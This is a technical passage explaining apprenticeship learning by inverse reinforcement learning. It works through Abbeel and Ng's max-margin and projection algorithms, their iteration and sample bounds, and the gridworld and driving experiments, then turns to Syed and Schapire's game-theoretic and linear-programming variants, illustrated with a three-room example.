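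Something similar happens in the three rooms if the learner cannot enter C. The margin stays at 4.41 from round 2 onwards because no available policy scores better under a reward for being in C. The nearest mixture still stays in A in a fifth of its episodes. With rewards of (0, 1, 1) for A, B and C, the expert collects 9, as would a learner that always went to B, but the mixture collects only 7.2. Matching features as closely as possible makes the learner avoid B in some episodes because it would otherwise visit B more often than the expert does.

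### Choosing among the policies

When the loop stops, the learner has a set of policies. For every reward in the class, the set is guaranteed to contain a policy worth at least the expert's value minus ε, but the reward is unknown, so the learner cannot identify which policy that is. The table shows the values for the example when one room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

| Policy | Reward only in A | Reward only in B | Reward only in C |
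|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go to B | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Always go to C | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixture, 0.6 B and 0.4 C | 1 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

In each column, some policy does better than the expert, but none of the three matches or beats the expert in every column. A learner that chose "always go to B", the closest single policy to the expert, would score 3.6 less than the expert if only C had a reward. One that chose "always go to C" would score 5.4 less if only B had a reward.

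Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. In the first, the agent's designer tests the policies and picks one that performs acceptably. The designer may not need to test all of them, because by Carathéodory's theorem any mixture of points with k coordinates can be rewritten as a mixture of at most k + 1 of those points. In a plane, for example, one can cut any polygon into triangles whose corners are corners of the polygon, so every point inside it is a mixture of at most three corners.

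Applying the theorem to the mixture nearest to the expert gives at most k + 1 policies whose mixture is within ε of µ_E. Under any reward in the class, that mixture's value is an average of its policies' values and is at most ε below the expert's. At least one of the policies must do at least as well as the average, so the designer can find a good one by testing only these k + 1. In the example, the designer has to test only B and C, the two policies in the mixture. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation, which had 15 features, they ran the loop for 30 iterations and chose a policy by inspection. Using the theorem, they would have needed to test at most 16 policies. With the 64 features of their grid, the limit is 65, which reduces the testing only if the loop runs for more than 65 rounds.

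The second way needs no human judgement. The learner finds the mixture nearest to µ_E by solving another quadratic program,

minimise ‖µ_E − Σ λⱼµⱼ‖₂
subject to λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = 1

The learner then draws policy j with probability λⱼ at the start of each episode. The distance is at most ε when the loop stops, so the mixture's value is within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class. The learner can also convert the mixture into a single policy, which *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* describes as simpler and more natural.

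The mixture is safer if nobody can judge the policies, but inspecting them can lead to a better result. If only C has a reward and the designer can recognise good behaviour, the designer will choose "always go to C" and collect 9, while the expert and the mixture collect 3.6. The designer's choice supplies information about the reward that was missing from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng assume a perfect choice of this kind in their gridworld experiments, since they measure performance by the value of the best policy in the set. They could identify that policy because they had generated the rewards themselves. In an application, someone would have to recognise it without knowing the reward.

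The version of the loop in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook instead returns the single policy whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. They treat a small margin as a sign that the learned policy matches the expert closely enough, but the margin measures only the expert's distance from the best mixture of policies. For the expert in the example, this version would return "always go to B", which is 5.09 away from the expert even though the margin t is zero.

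### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm, the projection method, needs no quadratic program or SVM while the loop is running. The learner keeps a running point m, the feature expectations of one particular mixture of its policies, and uses the difference between µ_E and m as its next reward:

w = µ_E − m and t = ‖µ_E − m‖₂

This w does not generally have length 1, which makes no difference to the optimal policy. In the first round, m is the starting policy's feature expectations. After that, the learner finds an optimal policy for w·φ, with feature expectations µ_new, and moves m to the point nearest to µ_E on the line through m and µ_new. If d = µ_new − m, the squared distance from µ_E after a step of size α along this line is

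‖µ_E − m − αd‖² = ‖µ_E − m‖² − 2α d·(µ_E − m) + α²‖d‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the update:

α = d·(µ_E − m) / ‖d‖²
m ← m + αd

The projection step takes only a few dot products. The new policy gets a share of α in the mixture, and the earlier policies' shares are multiplied by 1 − α.

For those shares to be probabilities, α has to lie between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng show that it does when the learner knows µ_E exactly. Write e for µ_E − m, which is not zero while the loop is running. The new policy is optimal for the reward e·φ, so e·µ_new ≥ e·µ_E. Subtracting e·m from both sides gives d·e ≥ e·e, so α is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

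(d·e)² ≤ (d·d)(e·e) ≤ (d·d)(d·e)

and dividing by d·e gives d·e ≤ d·d, which means that α is at most 1.

This argument can fail when µ_E is estimated from a few demonstrations, because a lucky expert may do better than any policy does on average. Suppose an attempt to go from A to B fails 30 per cent of the time, leaving the agent in A, but succeeds on the first try in the only demonstration. The estimated feature expectations are (1, 9, 0), while the true values for "always go to B" are about (1.37, 8.63, 0). Starting from "stay in A", the formula gives α = 1.04, which would give "stay in A" a probability of −0.04. Zahavy and colleagues therefore limit α to between 0 and 1 when µ_E is an estimate. They also show that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for minimising a function over a convex set.

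For the expert who divides its episodes between B and C, the first two rounds are the same as before. The third is different.

| Round | Running point m | Share of "stay in A" | t | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0) | 100% | 11.10 | Always go to B |
| 2 | (2.8, 7.2, 0) | 20% | 4.41 | Always go to C |
| 3 | (2.16, 4.63, 3.21) | 12.9% | 1.44 | Always go to B |
| 4 | (2.03, 5.12, 2.85) | 11.4% | 1.30 | Always go to C |
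| 5 | (1.96, 4.79, 3.25) | 10.7% | 1.19 | Always go to B |

In round 2, the update gives "always go to C" 36 per cent. The other 64 per cent goes to the old mixture of one part "stay in A" to four parts "always go to B". The update can shrink these two shares together but cannot change their ratio, so the learner still stays in A in about an eighth of its episodes. The max-margin method searches over every mixture of the three policies, so it can drop "stay in A" altogether.

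In later rounds the projection method keeps finding the same two policies and gives them slightly larger shares. It can never remove "stay in A", because each update multiplies its share by 1 − α, which is zero only when α is 1. If the learner had started with "always go to B", the first update would have reached µ_E exactly, since the expert's feature expectations lie on the line between those of B and C.

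This slow progress affects the running point more than the set of policies. By round 3, the learner already has all three policies it needs, and solving the quadratic program for the nearest mixture once at the end would give the exact match of 0.6 and 0.4. Abbeel and Ng's original procedure includes this final step. Zahavy and colleagues replace it with a line in the loop that tracks the shares, so the learner always has a mixture policy with feature expectations m. That avoids the quadratic program, but in this example it leaves the learner 1.44 from the expert in round 3. The guarantee holds in either case, because the true distance to the nearest mixture is never greater than t.

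### What the last weights mean

The last w may differ from the expert's reward, even though step 2 looks for a reward that would explain why the expert behaved differently from the learner. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". In the max-margin method, w is the direction that best separates the expert from the policies the learner has found so far, so it changes as that set of policies changes.

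In the example, the learner first ranks B above C and C above A. One round later it ranks C first and puts B level with A, although the expert goes to B in most episodes. With a tolerance of 5, the loop would stop here, because t is 4.41. Gammelli and colleagues' version also returns the last w as the learned reward parameters. It would return the policy "always go to B" with a reward under which B is no better than A and the optimal policy is to go to C.

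A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem. In round 3, every reward with r_B = r_C ≥ r_A attains the maximum margin of zero. These are all the rewards under which this expert is optimal, including the zero reward, so the loop ends with the ambiguity that inverse reinforcement learning started with. Gammelli and colleagues list solutions with w = 0 and t = 0 as a weakness of the method when the expert is suboptimal, and prefer maximum margin planning in that case. Someone who wants only a policy, not a reward, can ignore w, because t = 0 means that a mixture of policies matches the expert exactly.

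In the projection method, w may not rank the expert above all the earlier policies. In round 3, w scaled to length 1 is (−0.80, 0.53, 0.27), and under this reward "always go to B" scores 0.96 higher than the expert. The reward only ranks the expert above the running mixture, which spends too much time in A.

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights found in their driving simulation generally make intuitive sense. For a demonstration of considerate driving, for example, collisions and driving off the road have negative weights, and the right lane has a larger positive weight than the other lanes. But Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found", so reading the weights as preferences can be misleading.

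In another demonstration, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The middle lane has a weight of 0.81, as expected, but the right lane has −0.51 and the strip beside the road on the right has only −0.015. Taken as preferences, these weights would mean that a driver who had to leave the middle lane should much rather drive off the road than use the right lane. The driver never did either, so the demonstration contains no evidence for that preference. Both algorithms make w proportional to the expert's feature expectations minus those of a mixture of earlier policies. The expert's entries for the right lane and the strip beside the road are zero, so their weights reflect only the mixture. The two weights therefore indicate that the earlier policies, weighted by their shares in the mixture, had spent about 33 times as long in the right lane as beside the road.

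## How many iterations and demonstrations are needed

The learner's guarantee applies only once the loop has stopped with t at most ε. The method is useful only if it stops within a practical number of rounds and needs no more demonstrations than an expert can give. Abbeel and Ng prove upper limits on both numbers. These limits grow only moderately with the number of features, but their values are enormous. Their experiments needed far fewer rounds and demonstrations.

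### How much one round achieves

Suppose the running point m is at a distance t from µ_E, and no policy's feature expectations are further than D from µ_E. After one projection step, the new distance satisfies

t_new ≤ t × D / √(D² + t²)

Abbeel and Ng call this result Lemma 3, and state it with a particular value for D. To prove it, place the origin at m. Then µ_E is a vector e of length t, and the new policy's feature expectations are a vector p. The squared distance from e to the line through the origin and p is e·e − (p·e)²/(p·p). Dividing by e·e gives

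t_new² / t² = [ p·p − (p·e)²/(e·e) ] / (p·p)

The square (p·e − e·e)² is never negative, so (p·e)²/(e·e) is at least 2p·e − e·e. The numerator is therefore at most p·p − 2p·e + e·e, which is ‖p − e‖². For the denominator, recall that the new policy is optimal for the reward e·φ. It does at least as well as the expert under that reward, so p·e ≥ e·e, and

p·p = ‖p − e‖² + 2p·e − e·e ≥ ‖p − e‖² + t²

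The ratio is therefore at most ‖p − e‖² / (‖p − e‖² + t²). This fraction grows with ‖p − e‖, which is at most D, so replacing ‖p − e‖ with D and taking the square root gives the lemma.

In the worst case, the new policy is no better than the expert under the reward the learner has just guessed, so m, µ_E and the new policy form a triangle with a right angle at µ_E. The legs have lengths t and D, and the new distance is the triangle's height above its longest side.

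### Theorem 1

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of µ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). All feature expectations therefore lie in a k-dimensional cube with diagonal √k/(1 − γ). With this diagonal as D, each round multiplies the distance by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²t²).

The published lemma has k instead of √k in the numerator and k² instead of k under the root, because its proof uses the looser limit k/(1 − γ). The proof of Theorem 1 switches to √k without explanation. The cube's diagonal justifies the switch. Without the switch, the limit on the number of rounds would grow with k² instead of k.

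While t is still above ε, replacing t by ε in the factor only makes it larger. The starting distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), so after n rounds

t ≤ ( √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²) )ⁿ × √k/(1 − γ)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = log( √k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) / ( ½ log(1 + (1 − γ)²ε²/k) )

For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, so n is about 2k/((1 − γ)²ε²) times the logarithm in the numerator. Theorem 1 states this as

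n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

The same limit applies to the max-margin method because it moves to the nearest of all available mixtures, and these include the point that a projection step would have reached.

In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, k is 64 and γ is 0.99. No value can exceed 100, so ε = 1 is one per cent of that maximum. For this ε, the formula gives about 8.6 million rounds, each of which requires solving the whole decision problem for a new reward. Abbeel and Ng's convergence plot covers 30 rounds. Its distance axis ends at the equivalent of 4 in the units used here, and Theorem 1's bound for reaching that distance is about 424,000 rounds.

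### Tighter counts from the same lemma

The logarithm comes from using the factor for t = ε in every round, although the distance shrinks faster while it is large. Squaring the lemma and taking reciprocals avoids this:

1/t_new² ≥ 1/t² + 1/D²

Every round adds at least 1/D² to 1/t², so after n rounds t is at most D/√n. D²/ε² rounds are therefore enough to bring t down to ε. On the grid, that is 640,000 rounds.

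The cube is also far too large for this grid. Exactly one of the 64 region features is 1 at each step, so the entries of µ always add up to 100. Two such vectors are at most about 141 (√2 × 100) apart, while the cube's diagonal is 800.

| Limit for the grid, with ε = 1 | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Using k, as in the printed lemma | 548 million |
| Using √k, as in Theorem 1 | 8.6 million |
| Without the logarithm | 640,000 |
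| Without the logarithm, and with D = 141 | 20,000 |

Even the last figure assumes a right angle in every round. In practice, a policy that is optimal for the guessed reward may score far higher on that reward than the expert does. For the expert who divides its episodes between rooms B and C, the projection method's second update starts at a distance of 4.41 from the expert. "Always go to C" is 7.64 from the expert, so the lemma guarantees a new distance of at most 3.82, but the actual distance is 1.44.

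### The projection method as Frank-Wolfe

Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm differently, using known results about the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. The learner wants to minimise ½‖x − µ_E‖² over all achievable feature expectations x, which form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. The direction of steepest descent at x is µ_E − x. An ordinary gradient method would step in that direction, leave the polytope and have to project back to the nearest point inside, which is impractical with so many corners. Frank-Wolfe avoids this projection by finding the corner furthest in the direction µ_E − x and moving part of the way towards it. Finding that corner means finding an optimal policy for the reward (µ_E − x)·φ, which is what the projection method does.

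The Frank-Wolfe reading also fills a gap in the short proof. The lemma assumes that µ_E is achievable, but an estimate of µ_E from demonstrations may not be. Abbeel and Ng leave that case to a longer version of their paper. The standard Frank-Wolfe result bounds the learner's distance from the best achievable point, so it applies whether or not that point is µ_E.

Frank-Wolfe can converge much faster when its target lies in the interior of the polytope. But an expert who is optimal for some non-trivial reward is on the boundary, where the method tends to zigzag. It did so between B and C for the expert who divides its episodes between those rooms.

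Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps". In each round the learner can also take weight from the worst policy in its mixture, and does so if this reduces the distance more steeply than adding a new policy. In the example, the first away step removes "stay in A", which still has 12.9 per cent of the mixture, and reduces the distance from 1.44 to 0.13. One more step reaches µ_E exactly, whereas the plain projection method is still 1.19 away after two more updates.

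With away steps, the squared distance falls at least as fast as exp(−ρn) when µ_E is achievable, where

ρ = (1 − γ)²C² / (8k)

and C is the smallest distance between a face of the polytope and the corners that are not on it (or any mixture of them). Optimisers call this a linear rate, and it makes the number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². In the three rooms C is 11.02, the distance from a corner of the triangle to the opposite edge.

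For a fixed ε, the new limit is not necessarily lower. When the algorithm starts at the largest possible distance on the grid, the new limit at ε = 1 is below 640,000 rounds only if C is above about 10. C depends on the transition probabilities and the features, but Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to use these to bound C. In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator, away steps had a clear advantage in results averaged over ten runs. Both tests used approximate planning and estimated feature expectations, and the advantage grew as more computation was used to make these accurate.

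*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) places the max-margin method in the same family, identifying it with "fully corrective" Frank-Wolfe, which re-optimises all the weights in every round and also has a linear rate. In their 2004 experiments, Abbeel and Ng report similar speeds for the two methods, "with the projection version doing slightly better", and Syed and Schapire read the result the same way, although the 2021 paper says the experiments showed the max-margin method converging faster. The reported result is consistent with the theory because re-optimising can't do worse than a projection step from the same point, but the two methods then guess different rewards and find different policies, so either may be ahead later.

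Total computation also depends on how much each round requires. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) identifies the need to solve a decision problem in every round as the main practical limitation. Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm has the same limitation, although its number of rounds grows only with log k. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) searches only among combinations of a few selected feature vectors, aiming to keep computation from growing with the number of states and actions.

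### Theorem 2

So far the learner has known µ_E exactly. In practice it estimates µ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of m recorded trajectories, and the error of that estimate depends on m.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). A feature's discounted total over one trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. With k features, the probability that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most k times this bound, or 2k exp(−2τ²m).

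Abbeel and Ng choose τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). If no feature misses by more than that, every entry of the estimate is within ε/(2√k) of the truth. The length of a vector with k entries is at most √k times its largest entry, so the whole estimate is within ε/2 of µ_E. The probability of failure is at most δ if 2k exp(−(1 − γ)²ε²m/(2k)) ≤ δ, which means

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The learner then runs the loop until its distance from the estimate is at most ε/2. The two errors add up to at most ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of rounds, a constant factor that the O-notation in Theorem 2 omits. For the grid, the number of rounds given by Theorem 1's formula rises from 8.6 million to about 38 million.

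With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the grid requires about 10 million trajectories, or about 600 from each cell. The trajectories must also be finite, so Abbeel and Ng cut them off after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps, about 459 here, which adds an error of at most ε. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses a similar cut-off in its classical version of the max-margin method, with a length that grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ).

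### Why the demonstration bound is so loose

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rearrange the formula to give the guaranteed ε for a fixed number of demonstrations:

ε = 1/(1 − γ) × √( (2k/m) × log(2k/δ) )

On the grid, this bound stays above 100 until m reaches about 1,005. The loss can never exceed 100 anyway, because no feature gap exceeds 100 and the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the bound adds no information for the first thousand demonstrations.

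The factor k is avoidable. It comes from requiring the whole error vector to be short, when a limit on the sum of the absolute weights only requires each entry to be small. If every entry of the estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the estimation error can change the loss by at most ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

provided the estimate is achievable, so that the loop can still get within ε/2 of it. That reduces 10 million trajectories to about 157,000. Syed and Schapire prove a bound of this form for their own algorithm, with a constant nine times as large, and believe that their analysis also covers the projection method. They cite personal communication with Abbeel on the point.

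The inequality also uses no information about the expert or the environment except the range of the feature totals, so it has to hold even for an expert whose total is 0 in half of the episodes and 100 in the rest. It counts a whole trajectory as one observation, even if the expert meets the same situation many times in it.

Brown and Niekum tested how much this matters with the projection method on 200 random 9 by 9 grids, with eight features and γ = 0.9. Syed and Schapire's bound gave a maximum loss of 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine, although no loss in that setting can exceed 10. Brown and Niekum call such bounds "too loose to be useful in practice". Their alternative samples many rewards, favouring those that explain the expert's actions well, and estimates a loss that the learner would stay below under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards. This estimate was 0.94 after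 one demonstration, a level that Syed and Schapire's bound would reach only after 23,146.

The two numbers come with different guarantees, however. Brown and Niekum's bound excludes implausible rewards, so unlike the worst-case bound, it needs a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward. When a demonstrator took random actions a fifth of the time but the model assumed near-perfect choices, their bound was often lower than the learner's actual loss.

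### Rewards that the features cannot express

Both theorems assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Recall that if the features miss the reward by at most e in each state, the loss can grow by up to 2e/(1 − γ). The guaranteed limit on the loss then rises from ε to

ε + 2e/(1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng say only that the extra term is proportional to e, while Syed and Schapire give the factor, 2/(1 − γ). On the grid, an error of e = 0.005, half a per cent of the largest possible reward, could add as much loss as the whole tolerance of ε = 1. More demonstrations and more rounds reduce ε but not this term. Only better features reduce it, and they have to be more accurate when the task depends more on the distant future.

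Syed and Schapire also account for the other approximations together: planning that is only nearly optimal, estimates of the learner's own feature expectations, and trajectories that end early. They prove that their algorithm tolerates all three in much the same way as the projection method does.

### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first tests used 128 by 128 grids divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each action had a 30 per cent chance of failing and producing a random move instead. Episodes started in any cell with equal probability. Each region had no reward with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random positive one, and they then scaled the rewards to sum to 1. They discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded regions as uninteresting. The expert followed an optimal policy.

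To compare the speed of the two algorithms, Abbeel and Ng supplied the exact µ_E and averaged over 40 runs. The resulting plot covers 30 rounds and shows convergence without estimation error, for one family of rewards and one kind of environment.

The other experiment varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and averaged over 20 grids. Abbeel and Ng ran their method once with all 64 features and once with only the features of the rewarded regions. They compared it with three ways of copying the expert directly:

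- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell where the expert has been seen, and moves at random elsewhere.
- The "stochastic" parameterised policy uses the same action probabilities throughout a region, equal to the expert's observed frequencies there.
- The "majority vote" policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in that region.

Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. Knowing in advance which regions had rewards reduced the number of demonstrations further. The two regional policies did better than mimicry at first but never reached the expert's level, because a good route through a region may require different actions in different cells.

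The result supports the argument that a reward can be a more compact description of a task than a policy. A few trajectories can indicate which regions the expert seeks out, and a planner can then work out how to reach them from cells the expert never visited. But the apprenticeship learner also had the exact transition probabilities and an exact solver, a large advantage over the three baselines, which used neither. Abbeel and Ng say they were mainly interested in how many times an expert must demonstrate a task, and the comparison is reasonable for that question. It does not show how their method would compare with a copying method that also used knowledge of the environment, or how it would perform when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

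The performance measure is also generous, since it is the value of the best policy in the learner's set under the true reward. An inaccurate µ_E does little harm if the loop still finds one good policy. Theorem 2 applies to a learner that can't use the true reward to pick its best policy and might face any reward in the class. This difference may explain part of the gap between a few demonstrations and 10 million. The tests also don't show how the method performs with a poor expert or unsuitable features, because the expert was optimal and the features expressed the reward exactly.

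### The driving experiments

The second set of tests used a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and can drive in any lane or beside the road on either side. Because it cannot brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features record the car's position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

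One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third style keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, and the fourth drives off the road but returns to the right lane to hit cars. The fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores all traffic. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on a discretised version of the problem and picked a policy by inspection.

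Abbeel and Ng published figures for six of the 15 features. The table shows the collision figures and, for each style, the published feature with the largest gap.

| Style | Collisions: expert | Collisions: learner | Largest gap | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | Middle lane | 0.4667 | 0.3196 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | Right lane | 0.7058 | 0.7447 |
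| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | Off-road right | 0.7058 | 0.7334 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | Collisions | 0.0600 | 0.0542 |

The expert's figures are all multiples of 1/1,200, rounded (0.4667 is 560/1,200), so they appear to be shares of the samples, not discounted totals.

Four of the styles match closely. The nasty learner spends about a third less time in the middle lane than its teacher, and correspondingly more in the other two. If the teacher cared only about hitting cars, the learner does better, with 14 per cent more collision time, but it does noticeably worse if the teacher also valued staying in the middle lane. The figures describe one policy that a person selected, so the gap does not show that the algorithm failed to match the demonstration. A mixture of the policies found in 30 rounds might have come closer.

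Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic each style. Nobody specified a true reward, so they could not measure the loss that their theorems bound. They also did not test any other method on the same demonstrations. Theorem 2 offers no support here, because with one trajectory, 15 features and δ = 0.05, its guaranteed ε is about 14 times the largest possible loss. The imitation probably worked because two minutes on a highway contain many similar encounters with other cars, all of which count as a single observation in the theorem.

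The experiment does show that the method can reproduce very different behaviour, including behaviour no designer would want, without anyone changing its reward by hand. Syed and Schapire later found the same in their own driving simulator, with just three features. Their bad expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second, and the projection method's policy had exactly the same figures.

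Policies with similar feature totals do not always drive similarly. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided every collision, then ranked three other policies by their largest gap from it in any one feature. A safe driver who preferred the right lane had a gap of 5.51, a driver who ignored other cars had a gap of 1.93, and one who tried to hit them had a gap of 4.11. The only safe policy of the three therefore ranked as the least similar to the demonstration. Because a car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, lane preferences dominate the gap unless something else indicates that collisions matter more.

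## Changing which rewards the worst case ranges over

Abbeel and Ng's method amounts to a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a policy, and the adversary picks a reward from a fixed class to make the learner's loss relative to the expert as large as possible. Abbeel and Ng's class, all weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, contains −w whenever it contains w, so the learner can guarantee doing no worse than the expert only by matching the expert's feature expectations. Many later methods keep this game but give the adversary a different class of rewards or add a term to the objective.

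### Features with a known sign

In a driving task, nobody doubts that collisions are bad, even if nobody can say how bad. Syed and Schapire use this kind of knowledge. They assume that someone knows whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, and reverse the sign of the harmful ones so that more of every feature is better. The adversary must then choose weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert:

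v* = max over π of [ min over w of w·(µ(π) − µ_E) ], with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner maximises its smallest lead. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the adversary had to choose first. The learner could then use the best policy for the reward the adversary chose, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v* is never negative.

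Suppose the three rooms have only two features, the indicators of B and C, and the expert waits one extra step in A before going to B. With γ = 0.9, the expert's feature expectations are µ_E = (8.1, 0), compared with (9, 0) for going straight to B and (0, 9) for going straight to C. A learner that matches the expert copies the delay or has an equivalent fault, such as staying in A in a tenth of its episodes. If B has a reward of 1, the learner collects 8.1 when it could have collected 9.

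In the one-sided game, the learner goes to B with probability 0.95 and to C with probability 0.05. Its feature expectations are (8.55, 0.45), which exceed the expert's by 0.45 in both features, so it beats the expert by 0.45 under every allowed weighting. No policy can guarantee a larger lead, because when B and C each have a weight of 0.5, the best possible value is 4.5 and the expert gets 4.05.

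The learner's trips to C protect it in case only C has a reward. They are not based on the demonstrations, in which the expert never goes to C. Someone who took the expert's trips as evidence that B is valuable would always go to B and gain 0.9, but would gain nothing if only C had a reward.

The gain also depends on leaving out A's indicator, which amounts to assuming that A is no better than B or C. If all three rooms had indicators, every policy's feature expectations would sum to 10. Exceeding the expert in one room would then mean falling short in another, so the learner could do no better than match the expert exactly. Requiring non-negative weights would add no information in that case, because adding a constant can make any reward on the three rooms non-negative.

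### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire find the policy with an algorithm that Freund and Schapire developed for very large games. It starts with equal weights on all features and repeats three steps for a fixed number of rounds T:

1. Find an optimal policy for the current weights.
2. Compute its lead over the expert in each feature.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by βᵍ, where β is a number below 1 and g rises with the lead, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

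A feature on which the learner is behind therefore gains weight. At the end, the learner mixes the T policies equally, without solving a quadratic program.

In the example, suppose the learner chooses B whenever the two weights are equal. In round 1 it goes to B and leads by 0.9 in B and 0 in C, so C's weight becomes larger. In round 2 it goes to C, and in that round it loses 8.1 in B and gains 9 in C. Offsetting that 17.1 difference takes 19 rounds of going to B, because each contributes 0.9. Every 20 rounds contain 19 policies that go to B and one that goes to C, so the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

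The guarantee has only one side:

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

If all the calculations and features are exact, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ when

T ≥ 81 log k / (2ε²(1 − γ)²) and m ≥ 18 log(2k/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where k is the number of features and m the number of demonstrations. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this gives about 1.7 million rounds. That is well below the 8.6 million from Abbeel and Ng's theorem but above the 640,000 that follow from their lemma without the logarithm. Because of the constant, the new limit falls below the sharper version of the old one only with more than about 218 features.

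Setting µ_E to zero also lets the algorithm work without an expert. In the rooms, the learner then splits its episodes equally between B and C and collects 4.5 under any allowed reward.

Syed and Schapire tested both versions in a driving simulator where the signs of the features marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. When the expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, the projection method's policy matched it on both measures. The new algorithm's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. When the expert deliberately hit cars, the new policy drove at medium speed with no collisions. It did exactly the same without any expert, so the signs of the features alone determined its behavior in that case.

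Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities, in which the learner estimates them from the demonstrations and treats rarely demonstrated actions as leading to a dead end. The number of trajectories in their bound grows with the cube of the number of states, and that cube is more than four trillion on the grid.

### When a sign is wrong

In the example, the learner's lead over the expert is 0.45 × (w_B + w_C). If C is harmful (w_C is negative), the learner still beats the expert as long as B's benefit outweighs C's harm. If only C matters and w_C = −1, the learner falls 0.45 behind the expert.

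A more serious error arises when the expert avoids something for a good reason. Suppose the expert stays in A because both other rooms are unpleasant, but the designer has marked both as good. The expert's feature expectations are (0, 0), so the learner splits its time equally between B and C and calculates a gain of 4.5. If the true weights are (−0.5, −0.5), it loses 4.5. In general, if every sign is wrong, a guaranteed gain of v* becomes a loss of at least v*. The expert's consistent avoidance of B and C is evidence against the designer's signs, but the algorithm treats it as incompetence.

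Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is uncertain. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is zero and the learner has to match the expert again. Doing it for only some features lets the designer choose where the learner may depart from the expert.

### The same game as one linear program

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire solve the one-sided game in a single step. Instead of mixing policies, they search over occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The program is to maximise b subject to

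Σ x(s,a)φᵢ(s,a) − µ_E,i ≥ b for every feature i
Σ_a x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a)P(s|s′,a) for every state s
x(s,a) ≥ 0

where p₀ is the start distribution and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The first line makes b the smallest lead over the expert. The second requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, the program has 65,536 values of x, far fewer than there are deterministic policies.

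Any x that satisfies the last two lines is the occupancy measure of exactly one policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σ_a x(s,a). This is also why one can convert a mixture of policies into a single policy. The mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of their occupancy measures. Each of these satisfies the constraints, so their average does too, because the constraints are linear.

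Syed, Bowling and Schapire measured how long each method took to find a policy with at least 95 per cent of the expert policy's value. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds and the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 308 seconds. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, they took 11 seconds and 1,128 seconds respectively.

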